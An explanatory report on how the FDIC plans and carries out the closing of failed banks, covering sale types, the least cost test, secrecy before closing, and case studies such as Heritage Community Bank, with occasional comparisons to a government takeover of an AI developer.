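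Comments on the main proposal closed on August 31, 2026, and it still appeared to be pending in early December. The FDIC has excused all covered banks from filing in October 2026 and throughout 2027. The first submissions under a new rule would be due at least 270 days after it took effect. If a large bank fails in 2027, the FDIC may therefore have to work from a plan that is about two years old, along with whatever its own staff and other regulators have learned since.

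Banks with at least two million deposit accounts must have systems that can work out, within 24 hours of a failure, which deposits are insured. In November 2026 the FDIC proposed to abolish this requirement and do the calculation with its own systems, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Comments are due by January 4, 2027.

The change would save large banks the cost of maintaining those systems, but it would leave the FDIC more dependent on its own technology. The FDIC Office of Inspector General reported that, at the end of 2023, the agency's work related to this rule was still the highest priority among the technology gaps it had identified for large failures. The proposal is safe only if the FDIC has largely closed that gap since then.

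### What the FDIC knows before it enters

When the FDIC has had time to prepare, it enters a bank on Friday evening with most of the information below. A custodian taking over an AI developer would need the equivalent of much of it.

- **Accounts:** the general ledger, which gives the closing team a starting point for that night's balances.
- **Deposits:** what kinds of accounts the bank has and roughly how much money is above the insurance limit.
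- **Assets:** the loans, securities and foreclosed property, with estimates of what they would fetch now and what the FDIC could collect by holding them.
- **Premises:** where the branches and other offices are, so that the FDIC can send people to each one.
- **Computer systems:** what the bank runs and how its technology is set up.
- **Contracts and leases:** which suppliers and landlords the bank depends on, and what it owes them.
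- **Subsidiaries and specialized business:** any derivatives, card processing, mortgage lending, partnerships with financial technology companies or foreign operations, which may need specialists on the closing team.
- **Known problems:** signs of fraud or serious faults in the computer systems.
- **Key people:** for a large bank, the employees whose help the FDIC will need first.
- **The next owner:** usually a bank that has already signed a contract to take over the deposits.

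## Choosing between a sale, a bridge bank and a payout

The FDIC can sell a failed bank to another bank, run the business through a temporary bank of its own, or pay the insured depositors and shut the business down. Its choice determines who serves the customers on Monday. By law, it must normally choose whichever option costs its insurance fund least.

The old bank closes in every case. The FDIC could once give financial help to a failing bank that stayed open, if the bank replaced its managers and raised private capital. The FDIC did this only twice after 1992, according to its handbook. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law after the 2008 crisis, ended the practice.

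### Selling to another bank

In a purchase and assumption, a healthy bank buys some or all of the failed bank's assets and takes on its deposits. The buyer, called the assuming institution, runs the business from Monday.

The FDIC's preference for a quick sale goes back to the banking crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, when it kept a large share of failed banks' assets and found them costly and complicated to manage. According to the FDIC's history, investors also became reluctant to buy because they expected the government to sell its stockpile later and push prices down.

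Sales differ mainly in who ends up with the loans. Suppose a bank owes depositors $950 million and holds $200 million in cash and securities and $800 million in loans. In a basic purchase and assumption, the buyer takes on the deposits but generally gets only the cash and securities. The FDIC pays the buyer about $750 million to make up the difference, less whatever the buyer offers for the deposits. The FDIC then has to collect or sell the loans.

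According to the FDIC's *Transaction Types*, the agency usually offers a basic sale when bidders have too little time to examine the loans. With more time, it can let bidders bid for separate pools of loans along with the deposits.

In a whole-bank purchase and assumption, the buyer takes nearly everything at a discount. If the buyer values the $1 billion in assets at $850 million, the FDIC pays it about $100 million, again less any payment for the deposits. The FDIC therefore needs far less cash on the day of the closure and fewer staff afterward. A few assets always stay with the receiver, including legal claims against the bank's former directors and officers.

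When bidders cannot tell what the property securing a bank's loans is worth, the FDIC may offer a shared-loss sale, in which it covers part of the buyer's losses on certain loans. During the 2008–2013 crisis, buyers accepted 20 percent or more of these losses. At 20 percent, a loss of $50 million would cost the buyer $10 million and the FDIC $40 million. Sharing losses lets bidders offer more for the bank, and the FDIC pays less if property prices recover.

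The disadvantage is that a buyer with only a fifth of the loss at stake has less reason to pursue borrowers who stop paying. The FDIC has to monitor the buyer's work for as long as the agreement lasts. Some bidders dislike the paperwork, and smaller banks may have little experience with problem loans, so the FDIC normally offers other types of sale at the same time.

### Running a bridge bank

If no buyer is ready but the business is worth keeping together, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a new, temporary national bank chartered by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It generally does this for a large or complex bank when more time is likely to produce a better sale. The FDIC must first show that a bridge bank would cost the insurance fund less than liquidation.

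The FDIC chooses which assets move to the bridge bank and which stay in the receivership. It uses the same cost comparison to decide whether to move all the deposits or only the insured part.

The old directors lose their positions, as do executives who contributed to the failure. The FDIC's board appoints the new directors and fills the most senior executive jobs, in practice including chief executive. The new directors approve the business plan and oversee management, but the FDIC's board decides how the bridge bank will end. The board can sell the bridge bank's business or shares, or merge it with another bank. Parts of the business can be sold earlier.

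The FDIC can operate a bridge bank for two years, plus up to three one-year extensions, but it has good reason to finish much sooner. Hill compared a bridge bank to a "melting ice cube" because customers and value tend to drain away while the FDIC looks for a buyer. After the California lender IndyMac failed in 2008, depositors withdrew almost $3 billion from its temporary successor in two weeks. The bridge banks of 2023 had the same problem.

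Customers and good employees may leave a bridge bank because they know it is temporary and do not know who will own it next. A government that took over an AI developer without a buyer would also need to persuade the company's engineers to stay and find people who could run it from the first Monday.

### Paying depositors directly

The FDIC pays insured depositors itself if it receives no bids, if every bid would cost more than liquidation, or if it has no time to arrange a sale. In a straight payout, it works out how much of each customer's money it insures and generally pays that amount on the next business day. The bank stays closed and the receiver keeps all the assets, so borrowers still have to repay their loans.

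In a payout, insured depositors get their money quickly but lose their accounts. They have to open new ones elsewhere and redirect their wages and automatic bill payments. The FDIC also loses the chance to sell the customer relationships to another bank.

An insured deposit transfer makes a payout easier for customers. The FDIC hires a local bank as its agent, and that bank either pays each customer the insured amount or opens a new account for anyone who wants one.

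If no other bank will take the insured deposits, the FDIC can create a deposit insurance national bank, which is a new bank with a national charter, limited powers and no capital. The FDIC runs it only to give customers time to move their money. In the meantime, customers can still receive wages and make automatic payments. This is particularly useful in places with few other banks. The law allows the FDIC to operate such a bank for up to two years, but most have lasted only 30 to 45 days.

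Uninsured depositors have to wait for their money while the receiver sells the assets, but the FDIC can shorten the wait with an "advance dividend", an early payment based on its estimate of what the assets will sell for. If it expected uninsured depositors to recover 82 cents on the dollar, it might pay 50 cents soon after the failure and the rest as it sold the assets.

### How the sealed auction works

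The FDIC sells failing banks by sealed bid. It chooses possible bidders by size, capital, regulatory ratings and location, and asks their regulators for approval before letting them take part. If the failing bank is minority-owned and time allows, other minority-owned banks get two weeks to consider a bid before the FDIC contacts anyone else.

A bid usually includes a price for the deposits and a price for the assets. The price for the deposits, called the premium, reflects how much the bidder values the customer relationships. The price for the assets is often stated as a discount from their book value. A bidder can submit several bids, such as one for all the deposits and another for only the insured deposits. It can also propose a deal that the FDIC did not offer, but the FDIC can consider it only if it has time to work out the cost.

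The FDIC generally prefers to sell the whole bank to one buyer. For a large bank, it may accept an "alliance bid", in which two or more banks bid together and divide the business. It can also take separate bids for groups of branches, which may attract smaller buyers. But this requires dividing the bank's deposit and loan systems, which is difficult while the bank is still open.

Bids ideally arrive one to two weeks before the closing, which gives the FDIC time to compare them, check with the winning bidder's regulator and get a signed contract before the bank shuts.

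The buyer has to sign before anyone knows the final balances. The contract therefore sets a settlement period, normally up to 364 days, for the FDIC and the buyer to correct errors in the accounts. The buyer may also be able to return some assets. Otherwise, the FDIC and the buyer would have to check every account and loan before the sale, and the bank could not reopen on Monday.

### The least cost test

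Under the least cost test, the FDIC compares every bid with the estimated cost of liquidating the bank. It counts only the cost to its insurance fund, and values money recovered later at less than money received today.

Suppose the invented bank with $1 billion in assets has $950 million in deposits, of which $850 million is insured, and no other creditors. The FDIC expects to lose $200 million on the assets in a liquidation, which would cost another $20 million to carry out. A bidder offers to take all the assets at a $150 million discount and to pay a $10 million premium for all the deposits. The FDIC would still have $5 million in expenses. The last column of the table shows the same bid with a $230 million discount.

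| $ million | Liquidation | Bid with $150m discount | Bid with $230m discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets on the books | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Asset losses or discount | −200 | −150 | −230 |
| Premium for deposits | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| FDIC expenses | −20 | −5 | −5 |
| Available for deposits | 780 | 855 | 775 |
| Total deposits | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Shortfall | 170 | 95 | 175 |
| **Cost to the insurance fund** | **about 152** | **95** | **175** |

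In a liquidation, the FDIC pays the insured depositors $850 million and takes over their claims against the bank. The FDIC and the uninsured depositors then share the $170 million shortfall in proportion to their claims. The FDIC holds $850 million of the $950 million in claims, or about 89 percent, so it loses about $152 million. The uninsured depositors lose the other $18 million.

In either sale, the buyer takes on every deposit in full, so no depositor loses anything and the fund bears the entire shortfall. At the $150 million discount, the sale costs the fund $95 million, about $57 million less than liquidation would. At the $230 million discount, the sale costs $175 million, which is more than liquidation, so the FDIC has to reject it.

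The test can rule out a sale that would reduce the total loss. With a $215 million discount, the shortfall would be $160 million, which is $10 million less than in a liquidation. But the fund would bear the full $160 million, compared with $152 million in a liquidation, so the FDIC would have to liquidate the bank. That would save the fund about $8 million, but the uninsured depositors would lose $18 million.

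The test can also favor a sale that excludes uninsured deposits. Suppose the first bidder offers the same prices but takes only the insured deposits. The shortfall is still $95 million, but the uninsured depositors now bear $10 million of it and the fund bears $85 million. To win with a bid for all the deposits, the bidder would have to raise its offer by more than $10 million. It might do so if the customers with large balances were the most profitable.

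The result depends heavily on the estimate of liquidation losses, which comes from a sample of the bank's loans. If the FDIC expected to lose $230 million on the assets instead of $200 million, liquidation would cost the fund about $179 million. That is more than the $175 million cost of the bid, so the bid would win instead of losing.

The FDIC has to take the cheapest option even when the difference in cost is tiny. Hill has suggested that Congress add an exception for cases in which "the difference is very small", according to a June 2026 report in the ABA Banking Journal. The FDIC could then accept a slightly more expensive bid that protected all depositors, or one from a buyer better able to take over by Monday.

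With the FDIC's old computer model, staff often needed days to process the bids, which was a serious problem when a bank was failing within a day or two. Hill said in October 2025 that a new model had cut the time to hours.

### The systemic risk exception

The least cost test counts the loss to the fund from one failure, but not the damage that failure might do to other banks. If uninsured depositors lose money at one bank, those at similar banks may rush to withdraw theirs. The systemic risk exception, 12 U.S.C. § 1823(c)(4)(G), allows the FDIC to set the test aside in such an emergency.

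The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend the exception in writing, by a vote of at least two-thirds of their members. With every seat filled, that is four of five votes at the FDIC and five of seven at the Federal Reserve. The Treasury secretary then decides, after consulting the president. The secretary must find that following the test would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that setting it aside would avoid or reduce the harm.

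The FDIC could then accept the bid with the $230 million discount and protect every depositor, which would cost the fund about $23 million more. It must recover the fund's losses from using the exception through special charges on the banking industry. The exception applies only to a bank that is already in receivership, so officials cannot use it to keep a failing bank open.

Officials can approve the exception over a weekend, as they did in March 2023, because it does not need a court's approval or a vote in Congress. The Treasury secretary must notify two congressional committees within three days. Large depositors may come to expect this protection and check less carefully whether their bank is safe. Requiring agreement from two boards and the Treasury secretary makes such rescues harder to approve, but depositors may still reasonably expect one if their bank is large enough.

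### Attempts to attract more bidders

Since 2025, the FDIC has been trying to attract more bidders, especially for large banks that fail with little warning. Possible buyers told the agency that its sales process was hard to understand. They also found its standard contracts too rigid for large or complex deals, such as a joint purchase by a bank and an investment firm.

At the end of December 2025, the FDIC published eleven sample documents, including sale contracts, confidentiality agreements and financing terms, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process* (2025). Potential buyers' lawyers can now study the usual terms before any bank is failing. This could save time in a two-day auction, although the FDIC warned that the documents might differ for a particular sale.

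Hill also wants to let more banks bid. He considers the current bidding criteria too restrictive for large failures, and said in October 2025 that the FDIC planned to re-evaluate them. He argues that finding no buyer, or only a very expensive one, may be worse than the risk that a buyer later gets into trouble. This is reasonable when only a few banks are big enough to bid, but if the buyer did fail later, the FDIC would have an even larger bank to resolve.

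The FDIC is also trying to attract investors from outside banking, such as private equity firms, which have a lot of money to invest but cannot take on deposits without a bank charter. They can bid for a failed bank's loans, sometimes with financing from the FDIC, or join a bank in bidding for the whole business.

The FDIC planned to start a trial in January 2026 in which it would approve some of these firms as bidders before any particular bank was for sale. Hill later said he expected to open the process to more firms before the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees*.

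On March 23, 2026, the FDIC ended a 2009 policy that placed extra conditions on private investors who wanted to take over a failed bank's deposits. The FDIC's *Recission of the Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions* (2026) explained that these investors had to hold more capital than other buyers of failed banks and follow stricter limits on dealings with related companies. If they owned substantially all of two or more banks, they also had to accept that one bank could be liable for another's failure. The policy also barred them from selling the bank for three years, according to S&P Global.

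The FDIC argued that these conditions could discourage bidders and make failures more expensive. Investors still have to follow the ordinary rules on capital, control of banks and money laundering. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) pointed out that an investor who would control a bank must still consider the Bank Holding Company Act, the federal law on companies that own banks.

Hill said ending the policy would not increase risk, because the ordinary rules would remain. That is true only if those rules are strict enough for a new owner taking over a bank that has just failed. The extra capital gave the FDIC some protection if the new owner also did badly, and the agency has given up that protection in the hope of better bids.

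The change does not solve the problem of getting a charter in time. An investor can apply in advance for a "shelf charter", which it holds until it buys a failed bank. According to Hill's speech *An Update on Reforms to the Regulatory Toolkit* (2026), the most recent applicant waited about 22 months from first applying to getting FDIC approval to bid. Hill also said that a nonbank had no quick way to buy an entire failed bank. The FDIC and other banking agencies were considering an emergency procedure, which would need to cover the charter, deposit insurance and sometimes holding company approval within a few days.

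## Keeping the closing secret

Every bidder the FDIC contacts learns that a bank is about to fail while its customers can still withdraw their money. If the news gets out, it can start a run before the FDIC is ready. In its internal *Proforma Manual*, a 2011 guide for staff who balance a failed bank's books, the FDIC called confidentiality "essential" for avoiding a run. Confidentiality matters most before the closing, because the bank is still open and the FDIC has no legal control over it.

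According to *The Resolutions Process*, a chapter of an older FDIC handbook, the agency was once reluctant to do much work before a bank failed, for fear that customers might panic and start a run. It now prepares before the failure and tries to keep that work secret.

Some planned closings never happen. In *FDIC Moves In Quickly, Quietly, Efficiently*, a Los Angeles Times report on a Texas closing in December 1987, FDIC regional closing manager Frank Norris said this had happened at least six times in his three years at the agency. Each time, a team was ready to go in when the bank's board found the money to save it. If customers had spotted one of those teams, the FDIC might have destroyed a bank that was about to recover.

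Secrecy also affects who bears the losses. The invented bank has $950 million in deposits, $100 million of it uninsured, and a $170 million shortfall in liquidation, so its uninsured depositors lose about 18 cents on the dollar. If half of the uninsured money leaves the day before the closing, the depositors who heard the news save about $9 million. Nearly all of that loss moves to the insurance fund, whose cost rises from about $152 million to $161 million. The uninsured depositors who stayed lose about 19 cents on the dollar.

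### Who knows, and when

The number of people who know grows steadily as the closing approaches. The table shows the usual order.

| Who | When they usually find out |
|---|---|
| The bank's regulators and the FDIC | Months ahead in a slow failure, or as little as a day in a run |
| The chief executive and the board | Soon after the FDIC starts work, though not always the exact time of the closing |
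| Valuation specialists and other contractors | When the FDIC hires them, often weeks ahead |
| Possible buyers | When the FDIC invites them to examine the bank, often weeks ahead |
| The closing team | While the FDIC plans the closing |
| The winning buyer | Ideally at least a week ahead, but sometimes the day before |
| Most employees | Just after the closing |
| Most depositors | That evening or later, from the news, the bank's website or a notice at the branch |

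The bidders, who sign confidentiality agreements, know about the planned closing. Staff at their regulators and at the outside company that hosts the data room may also know.

The winning buyer may have very little notice. The real estate news site GlobeSt described a June 2009 purchase in which the buyer inspected a troubled bank without its employees knowing what was happening. The buyer finished the inspection on a Thursday and bid the following Tuesday. The FDIC accepted the bid that Thursday and took over the bank at 4 p.m. on Friday.

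### The bank's leaders usually know

The FDIC keeps the closing secret mainly from the public and ordinary employees. An FDIC planning team contacts the bank's chief executive early to discuss logistics and get data on loans and deposits. In the older handbook, 5 to 15 specialists then visited the bank, which would be hard to hide from senior managers. The directors know too, since the FDIC asks them to let bidders in.

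Directors sometimes hand over the bank themselves. In the 1987 Texas case, the directors of USBank turned it over to the state banking commissioner and acknowledged that they could not save it. The chairman then went down to the lobby to tell the employees.

A failing bank's leaders have their own reason to keep quiet, because they are often still looking for new capital or a buyer, and a run would end that search. A government that seized a solvent AI developer against its leaders' wishes could not count on them to want secrecy too.

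But a bank's leaders can know it is failing without knowing when it will close. In CBS News' *Your Bank Has Failed* (2009), a report on the closing of Heritage Community Bank in Illinois, the correspondent said that nobody at the bank knew the end was minutes away. Heritage's leaders almost certainly knew the bank was in danger. Four months earlier, the FDIC and the state had ordered it to stop risky lending and increase its cash, and it had failed to find new investors.

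Washington Mutual's managers were still trying to rescue the company when the FDIC decided to close it, according to The Seattle Times' *WaMu's desperate last days* (2008). If regulators discover widespread fraud or money laundering, they may close a bank with little warning to anyone.

### How 80 people arrive unnoticed

The FDIC often has the most trouble hiding the arrival of its own staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2008 that 75 officials and contractors had slipped into a town of 3,200 people to close its bank (quoted in Calculated Risk, 2008).

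The closing of the Bank of Clark County in Vancouver, Washington, on January 16, 2009, shows how the FDIC keeps its plans secret. The bank had $468.1 million in assets, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General (2009), and about 100 employees. About 80 FDIC staff came to take it over. WVIA's *Anatomy Of A Bank Takeover* (2009) describes how they drove ordinary rental cars, arrived at different times and gave false names at the hotel.

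At 9 p.m. on Thursday, the FDIC told executives at nearby Umpqua Bank that they had won, and ordered them to tell no one. It briefed them at noon on Friday in a hotel about two miles from the failing bank's main office, where it had booked space under another name.

Just after 5 p.m., two FDIC employees and a state regulator went to the chief executive's office and told him the bank had failed. Another FDIC employee, posted by the door, sent the news to the rest of the team by phone. About an hour later, an Umpqua vice president who had been waiting in his car down the street got an email to come in.

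Todd Zalk, who worked at the bank, had spent that afternoon meeting people who wanted to open accounts. He knew the bank was in difficulty because the chief executive had compared it to a ship that had taken on water and might need help from a bigger one. But he did not know that the FDIC was in town. As FDIC staff came in after the 6 p.m. employee meeting, he noticed a newspaper photographer's flash in the parking lot. By then the FDIC had been in control for about an hour, so publicity could no longer cause a run on the bank.

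At Heritage, six weeks later, the FDIC team checked into a hotel as "CB and Associates," probably after the closing manager, Cheryl Bates. The operation was code-named "HAPPY," and Arthur Cook, the receiver-in-charge, told the team not to discuss it outside the meeting room. A few days earlier, the FDIC had held a secret online auction from its Dallas office. On the night of the closing, its staff entered all five branches at once, which kept news at one branch from reaching customers at another.

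Much of this secrecy depends on routine office work. Under the 2011 manual, the closing administrative assistant books the hotels and distributes information about the closing to team members. A hotel booking in the FDIC's name could reveal the planned closing despite weeks of care.

The FDIC sometimes tells journalists about a closing in advance. CBS News had access to both the Heritage auction and the closing team. Under older FDIC guidance, reporters who observe a closing must sign confidentiality agreements covering what they learn about the bank and its borrowers. The same guidance recommends telling local media as much as possible after the closing, because customers then need to know where their money is.

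### When the town finds out

These precautions can fail badly in a small town. Hartford-Carlisle Savings Bank in Carlisle, Iowa, had 15 employees when an FDIC team of 70 arrived in January 2000. An FDIC employee looking for office space told the city administrator she represented the fictitious "Hester Co." The team even waited until half an hour before the closing to bring in portable toilets, according to American Banker's *In Small Iowa Town, FDIC Plan to Close Bank Was Open Secret*.

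The secret got out anyway. On January 8, a newspaper reported that one of the bank's owners had left his job there, and the next morning a minister advised his congregation to spread their savings among different banks. The FDIC met bidders on January 12. Iowa's banking superintendent said such meetings always alerted large depositors and lenders. On January 13, the day before the closing, customers withdrew more than 3 percent of the bank's deposits. When the bank reopened, about 25 customers who had found out too late lined up to ask whether their money was among the estimated $15.9 million in uninsured deposits.

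It is hard to say how much of this was a leak. The owner's departure was a public sign of trouble, while the strangers in town and the bidders' meeting revealed the FDIC's plan. Online data rooms have since reduced the need for large bidders' meetings, but someone still has to enter the bank on Friday.

News of USBank's 1987 closing in Texas leaked. The FDIC had reserved 16 hotel rooms under a false name, and its staff claimed to work for "Tri-State Investors," but the local newspaper's afternoon edition reported the failure before it was official. Customers began withdrawing money in what the bank's cashier called a "mini-run." The bank closed at 2:13 p.m., about two hours after employees had learned the news. The leak did not stop the sale, because the FDIC already had a buyer, which agreed to take all the deposits.

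### The senator's letter about IndyMac

IndyMac, a California mortgage lender with about $32 billion in assets, suffered a run after a public warning rather than a leaked closing plan. On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer of New York wrote to the FDIC and the Office of Thrift Supervision, IndyMac's main regulator, that he was concerned the bank might not survive. The letter became public, and an analyst quoted by National Mortgage News warned that it could itself cause a run and a failure.

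Customers withdrew roughly $100 million on the following Friday and Saturday, about half a percent of total deposits, according to a company filing reported by HousingWire. Within 11 business days, withdrawals passed $1.3 billion, very roughly 7 percent of deposits. Regulators closed the bank on July 11.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, in *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), named the run that followed Schumer's letter as the immediate cause of the closing. It said the letter had taken away the time IndyMac needed to find new capital or a buyer. Schumer replied that the letter contained "no new revelations" and that the regulator had been "asleep at the switch," the Sun Journal (2008) reported.

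Both had a point, but the bank's condition supports Schumer more. IndyMac's shares had traded below $2 since May, and it held more than $10 billion in mortgages it could not sell. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) put the run at $1.55 billion. It found that the run had contributed to the timing of the failure, but that the underlying cause was the unsound way the bank had operated.

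The inspector general also criticized the regulator, which had taken no enforcement action until June 2008. IndyMac was not on the list of problem banks that the regulator supplied that month. This record gave the regulator an obvious reason to blame the letter. Still, the letter probably left the FDIC less time to prepare, and that time is valuable even when a bank can't be saved.

### Washington Mutual's Thursday closing

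Regulators worried that even routine statistics could reveal Washington Mutual's trouble. The FDIC does not name the banks on its problem list, but every quarter it publishes their combined assets. Lowering Washington Mutual's rating would have added it to the list, and the bank was so large that analysts could easily have identified it from the jump in the total. According to American Banker's *FDIC's 'Big One'*, this was one reason the Office of Thrift Supervision resisted lowering the rating. The agency finally lowered it on September 18, 2008.

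By then the public had plenty of other evidence. WaMu's shares eventually fell 95 percent from their 52-week high, and Standard & Poor's cut its credit rating on Wednesday, September 24, according to 6abc's *JPMorgan to buy WaMu deposits, branches*. Many people expected a seizure. Customers were already withdrawing billions of dollars, so a leak of the closing plan cannot have started the run.

Regulators had planned to close Washington Mutual on Friday, September 26. Four banks bid for it on Wednesday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Feds seize, sell WaMu in biggest U.S. bank failure*, and news of the closing then began to leak. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, said "press leaks" had persuaded regulators to act a day early, before rumors could unnerve depositors.

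At the average rate of the run so far, the bank would have lost about $1.7 billion in deposits in another day. News of an imminent closing could have made Friday's withdrawals much larger than average.

Closing early was practical because the FDIC had already chosen JPMorgan Chase as the buyer. JPMorgan took all the deposits, so the FDIC did not have to work out overnight which accounts were insured. It also paid $1.9 billion, enough to spare the insurance fund any loss. The leak deprived the regulators of the weekend but apparently did little other harm. Branches opened on Friday morning as usual, and the FDIC said that day that it had seen no sign of further runs.

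### What the FDIC does when secrecy fails

The FDIC's best response to a leak is to close the bank early, but to do that it needs a buyer that is ready to take over. If bidders are still examining the loans, the agency has to give them less time or sell them less of the bank. It will then probably get a lower price, as research cited in the FDIC's history of the 2008–2013 crisis suggests. The FDIC may not be able to reject a low offer and wait, as an ordinary seller could, because the bank may run out of cash first.

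If there is no acceptable buyer, the FDIC has to use a payout or, as after the very public run on Silicon Valley Bank, a bridge bank. At IndyMac, it ran a newly chartered successor as conservator and did not complete a sale until 2009. The failure cost an estimated $12.4 billion, the most in the agency's history at the time. Most of that loss probably came from bad mortgages IndyMac had made long before Schumer's letter.

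## The closing weekend, hour by hour

On the evening of Friday, February 27, 2009, Illinois regulators closed Heritage Community Bank, which had made ruinous real estate loans. Twelve weeks earlier, the bank had $232.9 million in assets and $218.6 million in deposits, according to the FDIC announcement quoted in *Bank Failure #15 in 2009* (Calculated Risk, 2009). A television crew followed the closing team that night and returned the next morning, when the branches opened under the name of MB Financial, a Chicago bank.

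Community Bank and Trust - West Georgia, the LaGrange, Georgia, bank that failed on May 1, 2026, was about the same size, with $288 million in assets and three branches, according to FDIC's *Anchor Bank Assumes Insured Deposits of Community Bank and Trust* (2026). Some exact times missing for Heritage come from the January 2009 closing of the Bank of Clark County. The general procedures below come mostly from the FDIC's 2011 manual for accounting staff, so a particular closing may have differed.

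### The order and the first hour

At Heritage, the FDIC waited for the last customer to leave. Then Cheryl Bates, the closing manager, and Arthur Cook, the receiver-in-charge, went in. As their team entered all the branches, the chief executive, John Saphir, learned that the bank was no longer his, CBS News reported.

Officials walked into the Bank of Clark County at 5:01 p.m. to tell the chief executive it had failed, and the FDIC's on-site manager had been told by 5:04, according to WVIA. A few FDIC employees were already inside, quietly securing the cash and vaults.

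In the Georgia closing, the state's banking department seized the bank under its own authority in Georgia law, and a county court appointed the FDIC as receiver. The appointment took effect when the department took possession, according to the Georgia Department of Banking and Finance's *Department of Banking and Finance Takes Possession of Community Bank & Trust* (2026).

Most of the closing team stays outside until the employees have heard the news. Henry Schuster, the producer of the Heritage broadcast, recalled shivering in the parking lot while two FDIC officials spoke to the staff (Schuster, in *When Stories Collide*). The FDIC then posted a public notice, which was also the signal for a team of nearly 80 people to take over the bank. At Clark County, FDIC employees were spreading into offices, hallways and storage rooms by 6:20 p.m. They taped handmade signs to the doors to show which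 team was working where.

It is unclear how many sites the FDIC had to enter at Heritage. CBS News counted five branches, while the FDIC inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heritage Community Bank, Glenwood, Illinois* (2009) lists three full-service branches and a loan servicing center. The figures would match if the broadcast counted the loan center and a separate main office as branches. The FDIC put eight people at each branch, according to Emptywheel's *The FDIC Takes Over a Bank* (2009), a blog post about the broadcast. With five sites, that would be 40 people, about half the team.

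### Who does what

The closing team consists of smaller teams, each with its own manager. These are the main roles in the 2011 FDIC manual:

| Role | Main work during the closing |
|---|---|
| Receiver-in-charge | Makes the decisions on site and refers larger ones to senior officials |
| Closing manager | Assigns staff, coordinates the teams and handles questions from the press |
| Facilities manager | Gets the team into the building, arranges security and workspace, and lists the contents of vaults and offices |
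| Information technology manager | Secures and supports the computers and supplies account data to the other teams |
| Branch coordinator | Directs the work at the branches |
| Asset manager | Lists and takes control of the loans |
| Financial manager | Runs the accounting |
| Claims agent-in-charge | Works out which deposits are insured, where necessary, and notifies other creditors |
| Investigator-in-charge | Collects evidence for lawsuits against directors, accountants and others, and for possible criminal cases |
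| Lead closing attorney | Advises on legal questions and takes over the bank's existing lawsuits |
| Payroll manager | Arranges pay for the failed bank's employees |
| Ombudsman | Answers questions and complaints from customers, employees and the public |

The receiver-in-charge starts work before the closing and stays responsible until the FDIC moves the receivership to one of its offices. Most of the other staff finish within days. Outside contractors do some of the work, especially the accounting. FDIC employees may not supervise a contractor's staff directly, so they normally return faulty work to the contractor's team leader.

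A small bank still needs most of these specialists, so the size of the team is not proportional to the bank's assets. The FDIC sent about 80 people each to Heritage and the Bank of Clark County, although Clark County had roughly $450 million in assets, almost twice as much as Heritage. That is about 34 people per $100 million of assets at Heritage and 18 at Clark County. Even Hartford-Carlisle, a tiny bank, had a team of 70.

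The buyer can bring more people than the FDIC. At Clark County, about 100 Umpqua employees and 50 of the failed bank's staff worked with the FDIC team over the weekend. In total, about 230 people worked on closing a bank that normally employed 100.

### Securing the building and the records

The receiver first takes custody of the premises and all the records, loans and other assets, according to the FDIC handbook. It then posts notices at the bank and online. At Heritage, the team took control of the bank's website, added a message that all deposits were safe and told the press.

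Cash is the easiest thing to steal, so the Clark County team counted all of it by hand, which took three hours. The team also checked the safe deposit boxes, went through desk drawers and threw away the old letterhead.

The FDIC checks that each area is under control mainly through lists and signatures. The branches send the accounting team their tellers' count sheets, reports on the money in cash machines and a signed receipt. The facilities manager lists what is in the vaults, including postage meters, and the buyer signs for certain items it takes. The asset team lists the loans, and the buyer signs for those too. An assistant to the receiver-in-charge combines the results into one inventory of everything the bank owned and owed.

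These records protect both sides. If $20,000 is missing from a branch on Tuesday, the signed receipt shows whether it was there when the buyer took over.

### Computers and payments

At 6:25 p.m. three FDIC employees approached Ken Moody, who ran information systems at the Bank of Clark County. They handed him a thumb drive containing instructions for all the bank's computer systems and asked him to plug it in. The FDIC had to shut the systems down for perhaps an hour so that customers could not move money online while it worked out who owned what.

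Before the closing, FDIC specialists get copies of the loan and deposit records from the bank or the outside company that runs its account software, according to FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Resolution Planning Process* (2013). The accounting team uses these files to practice matching individual accounts to the bank's general ledger, its master record of balances. After the closing, the team repeats the work with the final figures.

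Control of the computers is harder to confirm than control of a vault, because someone with a working password may be able to log in from outside the building.

The FDIC also has to decide what to do with payments under way. The accounting team records transactions the bank has completed, but it starts no new ones. If a bank officer approves a customer's $100,000 wire transfer on Friday afternoon but nobody sends it before the bank closes, the FDIC will not send it. If a teller accepted a $100,000 check that afternoon, the team adds the deposit to the customer's account, even if it arrived after the bank's usual cutoff. If the FDIC has to close a bank in the middle of the day, transactions stop at the time of closing.

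Banks also keep accounts at other banks, called correspondents, which they use to clear checks and make payments. The FDIC notifies these banks of the closing and asks each for a statement as of that date. It then compares the statements with the failed bank's ledger to confirm how much money is in the accounts.

The Federal Reserve needs earlier notice because it handles many of the bank's payments. Under the manual, the FDIC's financial manager alerts the local Federal Reserve Bank four or five business days before the closing. The Federal Reserve Bank then explains to the buyer which services the failing bank uses, such as wire transfers, direct deposits and cash deliveries. Before the bank fails, the buyer has to sign an agreement for the services it wants, which is partly why customers can still receive their wages on Monday.

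In LaGrange, customers kept the same account numbers, and direct deposits and automatic payments continued as usual, according to FDIC's *Frequently Asked Questions for Community Bank and Trust* (2026).

### Keeping the bank's employees

Cook told the Heritage employees that the bank had stopped paying them at 6 p.m. and that the FDIC had been paying them since 6:01. He also promised to pay them for unused vacation. The FDIC made a similar offer to the staff at Clark County, asking them to stay for the weekend as temporary employees. Most had planned to go home, and Moody's daughter was turning seven.

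The FDIC needs the bank's employees because they know how its records work. The morning after a closing, the financial manager goes through the ledger with senior employees and finds someone who can explain each account. A deposit clerk may know why the computer rejected a payment on Thursday, and a branch employee may know about money that isn't in the ledger, such as petty cash or the takings from a vending machine. An outsider could probably work out most of this, but it would take longer than the weekend.

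Almost every FDIC team has questions for the bank's accountants, so the receiver-in-charge decides which of the accountants' tasks come first.

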